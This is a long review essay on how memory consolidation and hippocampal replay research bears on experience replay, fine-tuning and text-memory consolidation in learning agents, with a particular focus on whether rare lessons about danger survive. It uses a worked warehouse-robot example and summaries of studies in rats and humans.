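# What memory consolidation research predicts about offline experience replay in learning agents

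## Replay in brains and in learning agents

Memory consolidation stabilises, reorganises or discards memories after an experience ends. Much of it happens offline, while an animal rests or sleeps. Engineers use past experience in a similar way to train learning agents, which are programs that choose actions and improve with experience. They store an agent's experiences and later train the agent on them, a technique called experience replay. *Learning offline* (Roscow, Chua and colleagues, 2021) traces the technique to the early 1990s, when it was used to help agents learn more from a small amount of data. Around the same time, neurophysiologists were independently finding that the mammalian brain also reuses past experience.

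Brains and learning agents both discard some of their experience, which may include warnings of danger. An animal might meet a predator at a waterhole once and drink there safely a hundred times, and an agent's records can be similarly unbalanced. The question is whether offline consolidation keeps frequent, rewarded behaviour but loses rare lessons about danger and, if so, how to bias replay to prevent this.

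### The hippocampus, the neocortex and replay

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, and the neocortex is the brain's folded outer sheet. According to the standard theory of systems consolidation, the hippocampus takes in a new experience quickly and holds it for a time. Repeated reactivation then spreads the memory across the neocortex until recall no longer needs the hippocampus. Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) write in *Replay in Deep Learning* that the neocortex takes over retrieval within several days, with several periods of sleep in between, but that full independence from the hippocampus can take months or years.

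The theory of complementary learning systems holds that the hippocampus, which quickly stores single episodes, teaches the neocortex, which slowly learns general structure, partly by replaying those episodes during sleep. Having two systems is useful because a learner that changes quickly can record a single event but is poor at extracting what many events have in common, while a slow learner has the opposite strengths.

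Some evidence does not fit the standard theory. Lee and Jung (2025), in *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective*, describe people and animals with hippocampal damage whose old memories of events were as impaired as their recent ones. Multiple trace theory explains this by proposing that detailed episodes always depend on the hippocampus and only general knowledge becomes independent of it. The disagreement matters for the memory of an accident because one event offers little general structure to extract, so the lesson may last only as long as the memory of the episode.

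Hippocampal replay is the sped-up reactivation of neural activity from an earlier experience. It is easiest to observe in rats, because many of their hippocampal neurons are place cells, which each fire mainly when the animal is in one spot. A run along a track therefore makes these cells fire in sequence. In 1994, Wilson and McNaughton showed that pairs of cells that fired together during exploration also fired together in sleep afterwards, but not in sleep beforehand (reviewed in Pfeiffer, 2018, *The content of hippocampal "replay"*). Later recordings found longer sequences, in the original order but faster.

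Researchers detect most replay during sharp-wave ripples, which are bursts of synchronous hippocampal firing that last about a tenth of a second and oscillate 100 to 200 times a second. Replay sweeps along a path about 20 times faster than the rat would move. Replay and ripples usually coincide, but *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) used a detector that ignored ripples and found that about a fifth of the replays examined in three rats had neither a ripple nor a burst of population firing. Looking for replay only during ripples will therefore miss some of it.

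Replay can differ from the original experience. Sequences run backwards as well as forwards, and Hayes and colleagues describe a maze experiment in which replay included shortcuts that the rats had never taken. Pfeiffer notes that reverse replay can follow a single crossing of a new track, so the hippocampus can, at least at first, replay an event that has happened only once.

Disrupting ripples after learning tends to impair memory. Presenting a sound or smell from the learning session again during sleep tends to strengthen it, although Carbone and Diekelmann (2024), in *An update on recent advances in targeted memory reactivation during sleep*, also report failures to replicate. The timing of the disruption matters. Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026), in *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning*, worked with four rats that already knew six pairings of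 a flavour with a place. When the experimenters stimulated the brain at the onset of each ripple in the rest period after new pairings, the rats failed to learn those pairings that day. The same stimulation 200 milliseconds later did not prevent learning. After an undisturbed night the rats performed well on the new pairings too, so the disruption had only delayed the learning. The evidence that ripples in waking animals support memory is weaker. Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, found that disrupting them had no effect on memory for locations.

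### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

A reinforcement-learning agent takes an action in its current situation, called the state, and the environment returns a number, called the reward, and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less.

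The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, a standard method, it corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future reward, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome received (including the future reward now expected) and the outcome previously expected.

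An imaginary warehouse robot stands at the top of a ramp with a parcel and estimates the value of going down at 5. It goes down, earns a reward of 1 for the delivery, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of α = 0.1, the outcome is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, the prediction error is 1.4, and the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 5.14. On the next trip the ramp is wet. The robot crashes and receives a reward of −100, and the episode ends with no future reward to add. The prediction error is now −105.14, and the estimate falls to about −5.4, so a single crash has turned a favoured action into one to avoid.

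That result depends on the designer giving the robot the full −100. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play seven video games from screen pixels, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. This made learning more uniform across games, but, as they acknowledged, the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Under that rule, the crash would lower the robot's estimate from 5.14 to only about 4.5, and the ramp would still look attractive.

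In a small problem, the agent can keep its Q-values in a table. Video games have far too many states for that, so Mnih and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the Q-values, and each update adjusted the network's weights slightly to reduce the prediction error. Because the same weights are used for every state, an update for one situation can change the estimates for others, including situations the agent has not encountered for a long time.

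### What a replay buffer does

A replay buffer is a limited store from which an agent draws past experience for training. Each entry is one step of experience: the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed. In the Atari system the buffer held the most recent million frames, out of ten million in a training run. After each action the agent drew 32 stored steps at random and made a Q-learning update from them. (This is offline learning in a thin sense, since the agent pauses only for the length of one update. Rats, too, replay during brief pauses in a task.)

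Mnih and colleagues gave several reasons for the buffer. Each experience can contribute to many updates. Random draws also break up the strong similarity between consecutive moments of play, which would otherwise make training unstable. And they dampen a feedback loop in which an agent that currently prefers to go left sees mostly the left-hand side of the world and learns only about that. All these reasons concern efficiency and stability, and Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists experience replay under "stabilization ideas". The 2013 design did not address which experiences are worth remembering. Its buffer "does not differentiate important transitions", and new frames always overwrite the oldest. Engineers have since devised samplers that favour informative steps, but *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the basic recipe unchanged, which is to keep the last N examples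 and sample them uniformly.

### Three kinds of offline consolidation in agents

Three practices count as offline consolidation in an agent: sampling from a buffer, fine-tuning a network's weights on old examples, and rewriting text memory. They can fail in different ways. A rare safety lesson is something learned from one or a few events about an action or situation that causes serious harm, and it takes a different form in each practice.

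A replay buffer stores single steps of experience, and training on them changes the weights of the value network. The warehouse robot's crash is a rare safety lesson, stored as one entry among perhaps a million. Uniform sampling gives it the same chance of selection as any step from an uneventful trip down the ramp, and eventually the buffer overwrites it. The network may still avoid the ramp after that, but if later updates weaken the lesson, there is no record of the crash from which to relearn it.

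Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned a great deal, such as a language model trained on very large amounts of text. To protect old abilities, engineers mix stored examples from earlier training in with the new ones. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, describe this as the dominant strategy against forgetting in networks that learn one task after another. They propose that agents should also have an "internal" regime, free of outside input, in which they replay long-term memories and distil them into their weights. In either case, the network replays only what somebody chose to keep. Any behaviour the mixture leaves out can disappear through catastrophic interference, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new material alone. Suppose a health assistant learned from four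 conversations to send people with sudden chest pain to the emergency services. If the next round of fine-tuning contains thousands of conversations about diet and none of those four, the assistant could lose the lesson, and nobody could check by looking it up in the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that once an experience is spread across weights, its scope is hard to localise and its source hard to trace.

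Text memory consists of notes that a language-model agent stores and reads back in later tasks, without changing its weights. Consolidating this memory means merging, rewriting and deleting notes so that the change lasts across tasks, which excludes shortening a conversation to fit the model's input. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that consolidates its notes after attempting the same task several times. A language model compares the attempts, drafts a lesson, checks it against related notes in memory, and specifies which entries to add or delete. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, from 64.2 to 72.9 per cent. A comparison agent that only accumulated notes improved at first but later did worse than an agent with no memory, so leaving notes unconsolidated also carries risk.

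Lessons stored as text can also be lost, either when notes are merged or when the agent fails to retrieve them. For example, a coding agent might have a note that a clean-up script once wiped a customer database because one particular setting pointed at the live system. Merging it with nine other notes about clean-up scripts might leave only "check settings before running clean-up scripts", which is true but nearly useless. The note might also survive intact but rank too low for the agent ever to retrieve it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". The same paper finds that raw episodes, the unedited records of single experiences, are especially valuable for rare and one-off events, because there are not yet enough cases to support a reliable rule. However, keeping these records takes up storage and makes retrieval harder.

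### From findings about animals to predictions about agents

Although researchers use the same terms for replay in animals and in learning agents, a finding about animals yields a testable prediction about an agent only when the two share a mechanism. Some step in the animal has to explain the finding, a component of the agent has to work in the same way, and researchers must be able to predict how altering that component will change the agent's behaviour.

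Replay may reduce interference between old and new learning in both brains and artificial networks. Hayes and colleagues describe the neocortex as storing memories in overlapping form, and artificial networks do the same. Mixing old material into new training should therefore protect the old material in both. An experimenter can test this by leaving the old material out.

Hippo is a poor candidate, despite its name. Song and colleagues cite hippocampal replay as their inspiration, but the system neither reactivates earlier network activity nor changes the strength of any connection. Its use of "surprise" also differs from the biology. A judging model labels an attempt surprising unless the task succeeded and the reasoning was sound, regardless of whether the outcome was expected. The label involves no prediction error, so evidence about how prediction errors shape animal memory is no basis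 for predicting what Hippo will keep. Hippo does resemble systems consolidation in a narrower way, since both turn particular episodes into general knowledge and might lose particulars in the process.

Experience replay in learning agents partly resembles replay in the brain. Dopamine signals appear to encode reward-prediction errors much like the one in the Q-learning update. But Roscow and colleagues note that the early buffers stored exact copies, drew them uniformly, favoured recent data and had a fixed capacity, none of which describes biological replay well. Hayes and colleagues add that brains often replay fragments of an experience, a practice they found unexplored in deep learning. Brains also treat novel experiences differently from familiar ones, they note.

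Lee and Jung propose a much closer similarity between replay in brains and in learning agents. In their model, the CA3 region of the hippocampus generates possible sequences of events and the CA1 region strengthens those expected to bring the most reward, which makes consolidation a form of offline reinforcement learning. On that view, a bias toward rewarded experience would be part of the design in both animals and agents. However, Lee and Jung have not yet settled how the hippocampus handles negative values, including those learned from danger.

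Findings about replay can fail to carry over even from one species to another. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 neurons and small groups of neurons in 17 epilepsy patients who had learned a short story about familiar people and things. Cells that respond to one of these people or things became active together again in slow-wave sleep, particularly during ripples, as rat studies would predict. But they did not fire in the order of the story. Niediek and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that the human cells were tuned to their concepts before the patients heard the story, whereas a rat's place cells can acquire their preferred locations as the animal explores. A prediction that an agent will benefit from replaying events in order would therefore rest on findings about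 rat place cells, with no support so far from human sleep.

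## How new learning overwrites old, and what replay does about it

Interference is the most promising mechanism that brains and artificial networks might share. A network's answers depend on shared weights, so training on new material also changes old answers, and ordinary training doesn't check whether they are still right.

A tiny network for the warehouse robot can show this. Its first input is 1 whenever the robot is at the top of the ramp, and its second is 1 only when the ramp is wet. To estimate the value of going down, the network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Suppose the ramp weight is 5 and the wetness weight is −10. The estimate is then 5 when the ramp is dry and 5 − 10 = −5 when it is wet, so the robot avoids the wet ramp.

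Now suppose that dry-weather deliveries become more valuable, at 12 each, and the robot trains on those alone. Each update follows the gradient of the error, which means that it moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error on the current example:

change in weight = α × (target − estimate) × input

With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the first update raises the ramp weight by 0.1 × (12 − 5) × 1 = 0.7. The wetness weight does not change, because its input is 0. The update improves the estimate for the dry ramp, from 5 to 5.7, but it also raises the estimate for the wet ramp, from −5 to −4.3. The wet-ramp estimate passes zero after twelve updates and eventually settles at 12 − 10 = 2. The robot will now drive down the wet ramp, although it has had no new experience of wet ramps.

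### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen showed that new learning could completely disrupt old learning in connectionist networks, an effect they called catastrophic interference. Researchers had known from the start that there would be some disruption, but many expected it to be mild. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how McCloskey and Cohen thoroughly trained a network on 17 sums that involved adding 1, and then trained it on 17 sums that involved adding 2. Within one to five trials of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent. Five trials later it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right.

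People forget too, but more gradually. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly's *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995) compares these volunteers with a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar task. The volunteers could still recall more than half of the first list when they had stopped improving on the second. The network had lost almost all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

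A network that gives a wrong answer may still hold some of what it learned in its weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn material it seemed to have forgotten, and found that it often needed very little retraining. French notes that later work found cases where more had been lost. Fast relearning is less useful for the wet ramp than for arithmetic, because the robot can relearn the ramp lesson only from a stored record of the crash or from another crash.

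One remedy is to make patterns overlap less, for instance by allowing only a few units to respond to each. French tried this and found much less interference, provided the network did not have too many patterns to learn. But the network then generalises less well, because it applies a lesson to new cases through the weights they share. A robot that stored what it learned about the wet ramp in separate weights would keep that lesson but would learn nothing from it about a wet loading bay.

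Animals may sometimes overwrite memories almost as completely. In experiments that French describes, rats learned that pressing a lever would bring food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 seconds again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them. The two groups differed in whether the experiences came mixed or in blocks. Rats have a hippocampus, so having one evidently does not guarantee protection against overwriting.

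### Why two learning systems?

McClelland and colleagues used catastrophic interference to explain why the brain does not store memories in the neocortex from the start, if that is where they end up.

Their answer begins with the need for slow learning. A single experience is only a sample of what the world is like. A small learning rate makes each weight a running average over a long stretch of experience, whereas a learning rate of 1 would reset the weight after every event. Learning must also be slow because the best change to one weight depends on the values of all the others, so large simultaneous changes tend to undo one another.

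But an animal may have to act on something that has happened only once, so the hippocampus stores new events without changing the neocortex's weights. It then reactivates each event many times, mixed with reminders of other things, and the neocortex changes a little each time. McClelland and colleagues call this mixing "interleaved learning".

They demonstrated it with a network already trained on facts about living things, including robins, canaries, salmon and oaks. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they repeatedly presented the penguin by itself, the network learned about it quickly but began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. This interference was worst for the other birds. When they mixed the penguin with the original facts, the network learned about it much more slowly, but with almost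 no interference.

Interleaving works because errors on the old examples correct updates that would overwrite earlier learning. If a lesson about penguins makes the network more likely to predict that robins swim, the next robin example produces an error, and the resulting update pushes the weights back. Over many rounds, the changes that last are those that fit both birds. Mixing old wet-ramp examples into the warehouse robot's training would help in the same way. The ramp weight could still rise to 12, but the wetness weight would fall to −17, keeping the wet ramp at −5.

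In this theory, some memories may never reach the neocortex, because hippocampal traces decay. McClelland and colleagues expected the neocortex to learn what an event has in common with others quite easily, but they thought the details peculiar to that event would often be lost before consolidation was complete. They also wrote that arbitrary material encountered only once can be consolidated if the brain reinstates it often enough, so whether the memory of a single accident lasts would depend on how often it is replayed.

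### New learning that fits what is already known

Experiments by Tse and colleagues showed that the neocortex can learn quickly, contrary to what the 1995 theory implied. Their rats spent several weeks learning where in an arena to find food of six different flavours. They then learned the places for two new flavours in a single session, and still remembered them after the experimenters removed the hippocampus two days later. In an unfamiliar arena, they again learned slowly.

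McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*, revised the theory to account for this. A schema is an organised body of knowledge in which each item has a place. The original living-things network could learn about a trout that resembled the known salmon, or a cardinal that resembled the known robin, quickly and with very little interference, even without interleaving. The weights that produce "bird" answers already existed, so the network only had to connect a new name to them. The penguin, which combined the category of a bird with the abilities of a fish, was still slow and disruptive. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, accordingly describe neocortical learning as "prior-knowledge dependent" rather than slow. (A later revision by Sun and colleagues ties consolidation to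 whether it improves generalisation.)

Most new things fit existing knowledge only in part. In *Integration of new information in memory*, McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) taught a simpler network about a sparrowhawk after it had learned about a sparrow and a hawk. The sparrowhawk was small like the sparrow and fierce like the hawk, and it had one feature of its own. Trained on the sparrowhawk alone, the network cut its squared error from 9 to about 2.5 almost immediately by treating the sparrowhawk as an average bird. Learning the rest damaged its earlier learning about the sparrow and the hawk. Interleaving largely prevented this damage, but the network then took as long to learn what distinguished the sparrowhawk as it would have from scratch.

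According to the same paper, the rats may have needed only the easy kind of learning, because the two new feeding places were right next to familiar ones.

A lesson about danger is likely to resemble the sparrowhawk example. Most of what the robot could learn from its crash is familiar, namely that this is a ramp and that it leads down to the delivery point. The important part is the exception, that going down was a mistake this time. If the network behaves like the ones in these simulations, it will learn the familiar part quickly and treat the wet ramp as an average ramp. It will need slow, interleaved learning to pick up the exception.

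### Interleaving protects only what is in the mix

If an old answer never comes up during new training, any errors that develop in it go uncorrected. The answer may still survive if the new material has little to do with it. In the sparrowhawk simulation, training on the new bird alone did not harm the network's answers about trees and flowers, which shared no features with animals.

McClelland and colleagues used this to reduce the number of presentations replay needs. In each round they presented the sparrowhawk and the two known birds once each, the two fish a fifth as often, and the plants not at all. This took 3.4 presentations a round instead of 9, and the network learned just as well per round as with full interleaving. Spreading the same 3.4 presentations evenly over the old items made learning slower. Replay should therefore concentrate on whatever most resembles the new material,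 which for a robot training on dry ramps is the wet ramp. Choosing what to replay is harder in real networks, because their knowledge does not divide neatly into categories such as plants and animals, and an engineer may not know which old behaviours overlap with the new ones.

Including an example does not settle how much influence it will have. Suppose the robot loses its wetness sensor, so that one weight, w, has to give the value of both the dry ramp and the wet one. Each delivery counts as 1 and each crash as −1, as under the Atari rule, and the robot replays 99 dry trips for every wet one. A dry replay moves the weight by α(1 − w) and a wet one by α(−1 − w). The weight stops drifting when these pulls balance:

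0.99 × (1 − w) + 0.01 × (−1 − w) = 0

w = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

Each wet replay briefly lowers the weight, and the dry trips that follow raise it again. Without any crashes in the mix, the weight would settle at 1, so replaying the crash one time in a hundred has lowered it by just 0.02. An even mix would bring it to 0. Even at 99 to 1, restoring the full penalty of −100 would bring it to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. That is just low enough to keep the robot off the ramp, but the robot would then avoid it in dry weather too. No replay ratio or penalty gives the right answer for both the wet and dry ramps, because they share a single weight.

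With the sensor working again, a ramp weight of 1 and a wetness weight of −2 would be right for both the dry and wet ramps. Mixed replay will eventually reach them, but slowly, because the wetness weight changes only when the robot replays a wet trip. If that weight starts at 0, with the ramp weight already at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, halving the error on the wet ramp takes about 700 updates, compared with about seven for an error on the dry ramp when the robot trains on dry trips alone. If the wet trips disappear from the buffer before the robot has finished learning from them, the wetness weight stops changing, and later changes to the ramp weight will shift the wet-ramp estimate with no wet trips to correct it.

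The mix of old and new memories therefore matters, but Kumaran and colleagues leave open which old memories accompany a new one in the brain. The hippocampus might replay everything recent, or only related events. Or the neocortex might produce patterns that fit its general knowledge without replaying any particular episode.

This last possibility could be bad for exceptions. Barry and Love (2022), in *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation*, built an image-recognition network that replayed invented examples. For each category, they measured the average activity in one layer and how it varied, then drew new patterns from that distribution. This helped the network recognise images it had not seen before. But patterns drawn around an average will mostly be typical, so a robot that replayed ramp trips this way would seldom generate anything like its one crash.

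Kumaran and colleagues hypothesize that the hippocampus can also replay important events out of proportion to how often they happen. If a child has met many friendly dogs and then one aggressive dog, the hippocampus might mark the aggressive encounter as important and replay it more often, so that it still influences learning despite the many friendly ones. They suggest that this could go wrong in post-traumatic stress disorder, where repeated reactivation may make one terrible experience dominate. In the example of the robot with a single weight, this extra replay is a change in the replay ratio, and too large a change would spoil the estimate for dry ramps.

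Engineers who train language models on old and new examples face the same choice about how to mix them. Adding a separate memory does not necessarily avoid this choice. Dorovatas and colleagues point out that if the memory is itself a network that keeps learning, catastrophic forgetting moves there.

### Does sleep protect human memories?

If offline replay protects old memories in people, sleep might help them remember a list of word pairs after they learn a competing list. *The role of sleep for memory consolidation* describes how Ellenbogen and colleagues tested this. Volunteers learned pairs such as "blanket" and "village". Twelve hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake, half of them took a memory test immediately. The others first learned new partners for the same words, such as "blanket" and "rubber". Sleep improved recall more among the volunteers who had learned the competing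 list.

Ellenbogen, Hulbert and colleagues (2009), in *The Sleeping Brain's Influence on Verbal Memory*, report that people recalled more after sleep than after wakefulness, and that the gap widened when they then learned a competing list. The wider gap suggests that sleep does more than limit exposure to new material. Reduced exposure might explain why sleepers remember more before any interference, but it should not make their memories less vulnerable to a list learned afterwards.

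The result has not replicated well. Bailes and colleagues (2020), in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?*, failed to reproduce it, and so did Pöhlchen and Schönauer. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it first appears. In one study that Bailes and colleagues describe, a 60-minute nap that included deep, slow-wave sleep reduced interference compared with a 10-minute nap without it, but neither nap group differed significantly from people who stayed awake.

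Sleep may affect only some kinds of memory. *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects* (Liu, Ranganath and O'Reilly, 2024) discusses experiments in which people linked each of several scenes to two words and then practised recalling one of the two words. Sleep had no overall effect on how much they remembered, but it mattered when the two words were related in meaning and had been learned at different times. In that case, practising one word made people who stayed awake worse at remembering the other, while those who slept became better at it. In the model, when something was learned matters less during sleep, so replay can link related memories that would otherwise compete.

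Complementary learning systems theory could still be correct despite the failed replications. Catastrophic interference and its prevention by interleaving were shown in artificial networks, so those results do not depend on what happens in human sleep. The word-pair experiments are also a fairly weak test of the theory, because the neocortex should absorb arbitrary pairs slowly. Twelve hours later, people would presumably still rely on the hippocampus, whether or not they had slept.

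The replications weaken the further claim that offline replay protects people from catastrophic forgetting. Barry and Love wrote in 2022 that empirical evidence for this had not appeared, and that brains might have other protections, such as limiting changes to the connections that old knowledge depends on. The prediction that an agent will keep what it replays therefore rests on experiments with networks, with little support from the sleep studies.

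## Which experiences brains replay and keep

Interleaving protects an old memory only while that memory is still being replayed, and a sleeping brain cannot replay everything, so it has to favour some experiences over others. Researchers have proposed at least six signals that could guide this selection: how often an experience happened, how new it was, how much reward it brought, how far the outcome differed from what the animal expected, how weakly the animal had learned it, and how useful it is likely to be later. A single encounter with danger scores high on some of these signals and low on others, so its chance of being replayed depends on which ones the brain uses.

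The evidence is hard to compare because experimenters measure different things. Some count ripples, some decode the content of replay, and some only test what people remember the next day. Counting ripples doesn't show what the hippocampus is replaying, and it misses the replays without ripples that Widloski and Foster found. Better memory after sleep is consistent with replay but doesn't show that replay occurred.

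Decoding is the most informative of these methods. Experimenters first record where each place cell fires as a rat runs. When many of these cells later fire in a burst, a program divides the burst into brief slices and estimates the position that best explains the firing in each. The burst counts as a replay of a track if the estimated positions progress along the track in a more orderly way than in scrambled data.

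### Repetition and familiarity

If the brain replays frequent experiences more, a sleeping rat's hippocampus should replay a track more when the rat has run more laps on it. *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay* (Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor, 2023) tested this with four rats over 19 recording sessions. In each session, the rats ran 16 laps on one new track and between one and eight on another, with chocolate milk at both ends of each track, and then had two hours to sleep. During the first half-hour of sleep, the hippocampus replayed the 16-lap track about 1.9 times a minute and the other track about 1.1 times.

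The rats then returned to each track for about 15 minutes. When they slept again, the preference reversed, with 2.2 replays a minute for the previously less familiar track and 1.6 for the 16-lap track. Repetition seems to increase replay of a new place, but familiarity from earlier visits seems to reduce it.

More replay for more laps sounds like bad news for rare events, but the effect was much smaller than the difference in experience. Across the five conditions the rats ran the less-used track for an average of about 3.6 laps. The other track therefore had more than four times the laps, but only about 1.7 times the replay. Lap for lap, the less-used track got more than two and a half times as much. A replay buffer that samples uniformly would have kept the ratio of four to one. (Some of this flattening may be an artefact, since false detections add to both counts and pull their ratio towards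 one.)

Huelin Gorriz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of repetition, because a rat that runs more laps also spends longer on the track, pauses for longer in total and drinks more milk. Recency could also explain the reversal, because the rats always visited the less familiar track last. But it cannot explain the earlier result, in which the rats replayed the less-used track less even though they had visited it last.

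*Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* describes another finding in favour of repetition. Some inputs to the hippocampal region CA1 responded to visual cues that always appeared in the same place, while others responded to cues that appeared at random. The inputs for the fixed cues took part in ripples more readily. But this may reflect the cues' reliability more than their frequency, since an animal could see a random cue as often as a fixed one and still have less to learn from it.

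The 16-lap result counts against a simple preference for novelty. Both tracks were new that day, and the one the rats had barely sampled was still less familiar when they went to sleep, but they replayed it less. Novelty seems to matter more when an animal returns to a place it has not yet fully learned.

### How waking activity might tag a memory

A rat sleeps after it has left the track and the milk reward is gone. For reward or repetition to influence replay during sleep, the brain must keep some trace of it from waking. Researchers call this trace a tag.

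One candidate is the replay that occurs while the rat pauses on the track. On the first visit, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues detected an average of 53 waking replays of the 16-lap track and about 10 of the other. On the return visit, they detected 38 of the 16-lap track and 56 of the other. Sleep replay also favoured the 16-lap track after the first visit and the other track after the second. The number of waking replays accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in sleep replay, compared with 35 per cent for time spent on the track. Theta sequences, in which place cells fire in order while the rat is running, accounted for 39 per cent. Theta sequences could not explain the reversal, because both tracks produced about the same number of them on the return visit.

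This would explain why repetition and familiarity have opposite effects on replay. More laps mean more pauses in which the hippocampus can replay the track, but it replays a familiar track at a lower rate.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples*, found a similar link among laps of a single maze. Their mice alternated between the two arms of a figure-eight maze to get water. Activity across hundreds of hippocampal neurons drifted gradually from one lap to the next, so it reflected when in the session the mouse was running as well as where. Yang and colleagues could therefore work out which block of five laps a ripple was replaying. The blocks replayed most in waking ripples were also replayed most in the sleep that followed, with a correlation of 0.86 across 16 sessions from five mice. Replay in the sleep before the maze showed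 no such match.

The laps were nearly identical. They took place in the same maze, on the same day, for the same kind of reward, so differences in novelty or reward are unlikely to explain why some were replayed more during sleep. It is unclear why some laps had more waking ripples.

The recordings show which laps the mice replayed in sleep, but the task, alternating between two arms, didn't test whether they remembered a particular lap. NYU Langone, where most of the team worked, went further when the study appeared in *Science* in 2024. It announced that events followed immediately by 5 to 20 ripples became permanent memories, and that events followed by few or none did not last.

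Most of the waking ripples occurred where the mice stopped to drink, so reward might matter partly because it makes an animal stop. If so, an event that makes the animal run away could leave a weaker tag, although rodents also replay places associated with fear.

The closest evidence in people comes from *Theta oscillations tag episodic memories for sleep-dependent consolidation* (Denis, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-one young adults learned 160 pairs, each a word and a picture of an object, and then either had a two-hour opportunity to nap or stayed awake. Each person did both, a week apart. Recall of the pictures fell by 12 per cent over the nap and by 20 per cent over the waking delay. Scalp electrodes recorded brain activity during learning. During learning before the nap, theta activity (a rhythm of 3 to 8 cycles a second) was stronger for pairs that people later remembered than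 for pairs they forgot. There was no reliable difference during learning before the waking delay.

Denis and colleagues interpret the theta activity as part of a tag for sleep. People with more of it also had more sleep spindles (short bursts of faster rhythm) timed to the slow waves of deep sleep, and people with more of these timed spindles retained more. But the theta activity had no direct relationship with how much people retained (a correlation of −0.03). Nobody had told the volunteers that some pairs mattered more than others, so even if this is a tag, the experiment does not show what causes a memory to be tagged.

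None of these experiments interfered with the supposed tag, so it could be a by-product of whatever makes an experience memorable, such as attention. Deceuninck and colleagues did interfere with waking ripples, and memory for the locations persisted, which is some evidence against the idea that waking ripples determine what lasts. Tagging remains a well-supported correlation until someone blocks the ripples after particular events and then tests memory for those events.

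### Reward or surprise?

Some of the better causal evidence concerns reward. In *Post-learning Hippocampal Replay Selectively Reinforces Spatial Memory for Highly Rewarded Locations*, large rewards improved animals' performance on the more demanding versions of a spatial memory task they already knew very well, and this benefit was sensitive to ripple disruption. The proportion of replay events rose with reward size, but also with task difficulty.

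Almost any experiment that varies reward also varies several other things. If a rat finds milk at the end of one arm of a maze, it goes back, so it experiences that arm more often. It is also likely to be in that arm shortly before the session ends, which makes the arm the more recent experience. It stops there to drink, which gives its hippocampus more time to produce ripples. And because the rat is still learning, the milk is partly a surprise.

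Surprise is the hardest of these to remove. If a milk reward has a value of 1 and the rat expects nothing, its first prediction error is 1. Once the rat fully expects the milk, the prediction error is 0, although the reward is still 1. An experimenter who records only while the rat is learning will see reward and prediction error together, and could easily attribute an effect to the wrong one.

An older experiment hints that neither reward nor surprise is enough alone. Ramadan, Eschenko and Sara (2009), in *Hippocampal Sharp Wave/Ripples during Sleep for Consolidation of Associative Memory*, trained some rats to find treats in three fixed places and rewarded others at random as they explored. After early sessions, ripples during slow-wave sleep became more frequent in both groups. They then became much more frequent still in the rats that could learn where the treats were, and this further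 rise correlated with later improvement on the task. The further rise seems to have depended on there being something to learn. Reward cannot explain the difference because both groups received it, and surprise cannot explain it in any simple way because the randomly rewarded rats could never predict their treats.

Kleinman and Foster (2025), in *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, changed the reward within a session. Seven rats ran back and forth along a track for equal amounts of liquid chocolate at each end. After 10 to 20 laps, the amount at one end quadrupled without any signal. Ripples became more frequent at that end and tended to become less frequent at the other, where the amount had not changed. When the two ends became equal again, the ripple rate fell sharply at the end where the amount had dropped. The ripple rate for the same amount of chocolate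 could therefore differ considerably, depending on what the rat had been getting there and what it could get at the other end.

Kleinman and Foster used a drug to silence the midbrain's dopamine neurons, which carry prediction-error signals, in four of the rats. On new tracks, silencing them made ripples more frequent at both ends, even though the reward had improved at only one end. On familiar tracks, the ripple rate still followed prediction error, so the hippocampus must be getting some prediction-error signal from elsewhere.

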